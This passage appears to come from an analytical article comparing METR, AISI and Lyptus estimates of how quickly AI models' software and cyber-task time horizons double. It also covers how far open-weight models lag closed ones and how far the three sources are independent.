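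*Import AI 452 scaling laws for cyberwar* notes that Lyptus's newest results, for GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, also lie above both of its fitted trend lines. This is consistent with AISI's experience two months later, but it is weaker evidence because Lyptus included these models in its study rather than predicting their results beforehand.

### How closely the three sources agree

AISI used METR's results to calculate a doubling time at 80% reliability that it could compare with its own. It got 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included, which is close to its own estimate of 4.7. At 50% reliability, METR's and Lyptus's figures agree less closely.

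| Time horizon and period | METR, software | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 4.7 months (AISI) |
| 50%, since 2024 | 2.9 months | 5.7 months (Lyptus) |
| 50%, since 2019 | 6.4 months | 9.8 months (Lyptus) |

Software skills may really have grown faster than hacking skills. Lyptus's two-million-token limit probably also explains some of the difference, since it holds back the newest AI models most. Because at most one rate in each comparison has an uncertainty interval, there is no sound way to divide the gap between these causes, or to weight the rates by precision when pooling them.

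The three sources are also not fully independent. They all use METR's method of measuring difficulty by human working time, and they test many of the same AI models. A METR researcher, Joel Becker, personally funded one of the grants behind the Lyptus study, according to Manifund's page. The three sources' tasks and human timings are largely separate, so their agreement helps rule out an unlucky choice of tasks, but not a flaw in the method itself. For instance, if noise in long task times inflates the strongest AI models' results, it could do so in all three series.

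AISI matched open-weight models, which anyone can download, with earlier closed models that performed similarly on the same tasks. It gave each model five attempts at a fixed set of 70 tasks, so results from different years were comparable. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 from February. The matches stayed the same when AISI used all 96 of its tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens. Including its simulated networks, AISI put the lag between closed and open models at four to seven months, and Lyptus had found a lag of 5.7 months for an earlier group of models. This agreement is more convincing than the agreement between doubling times because it doesn't depend on how long people take to do the tasks. However, the lag only measures how quickly open models catch up, so it can't confirm how fast the leading models improve.

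### Two readings of the revisions

A sceptic could argue that the published growth rates are too unstable to support any claim about acceleration, because every rate moved by more than its users probably expected. METR's rate changed when its tasks changed, AISI's nearly halved in three months, and Lyptus's rate since 2019 was half as fast as the pilot's. Changing the start date alone can more than double METR's rate.

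The best evidence that growth was faster than published comes from results that came in after a trend was published. METR's original paper, from March 2025, gave a doubling time of 212 days, which implies a 2.4-fold increase over nine months, but the actual increase was about sixfold. With errors of a factor of two either way, the excess is 1.8 standard errors if the errors are independent and 2.5 if half the variance is shared. That is suggestive on its own, and AISI's results in April 2026 then exceeded a trend that was already much faster.

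The published doubling times differ widely, so plans that depend on one of them being correct have little support. A doubling time of 9.8 months multiplies the time horizon by 2.3 in a year, one of 4.7 months by 5.9, and one of 89 days by 17. Even at the slowest of these rates, the time horizon more than doubles each year, and the revisions give no sign that growth is about to stop. Growth has probably accelerated since 2024, because the acceleration appears in both software and cyber results and later AI models exceeded the trends, but its size is very uncertain.
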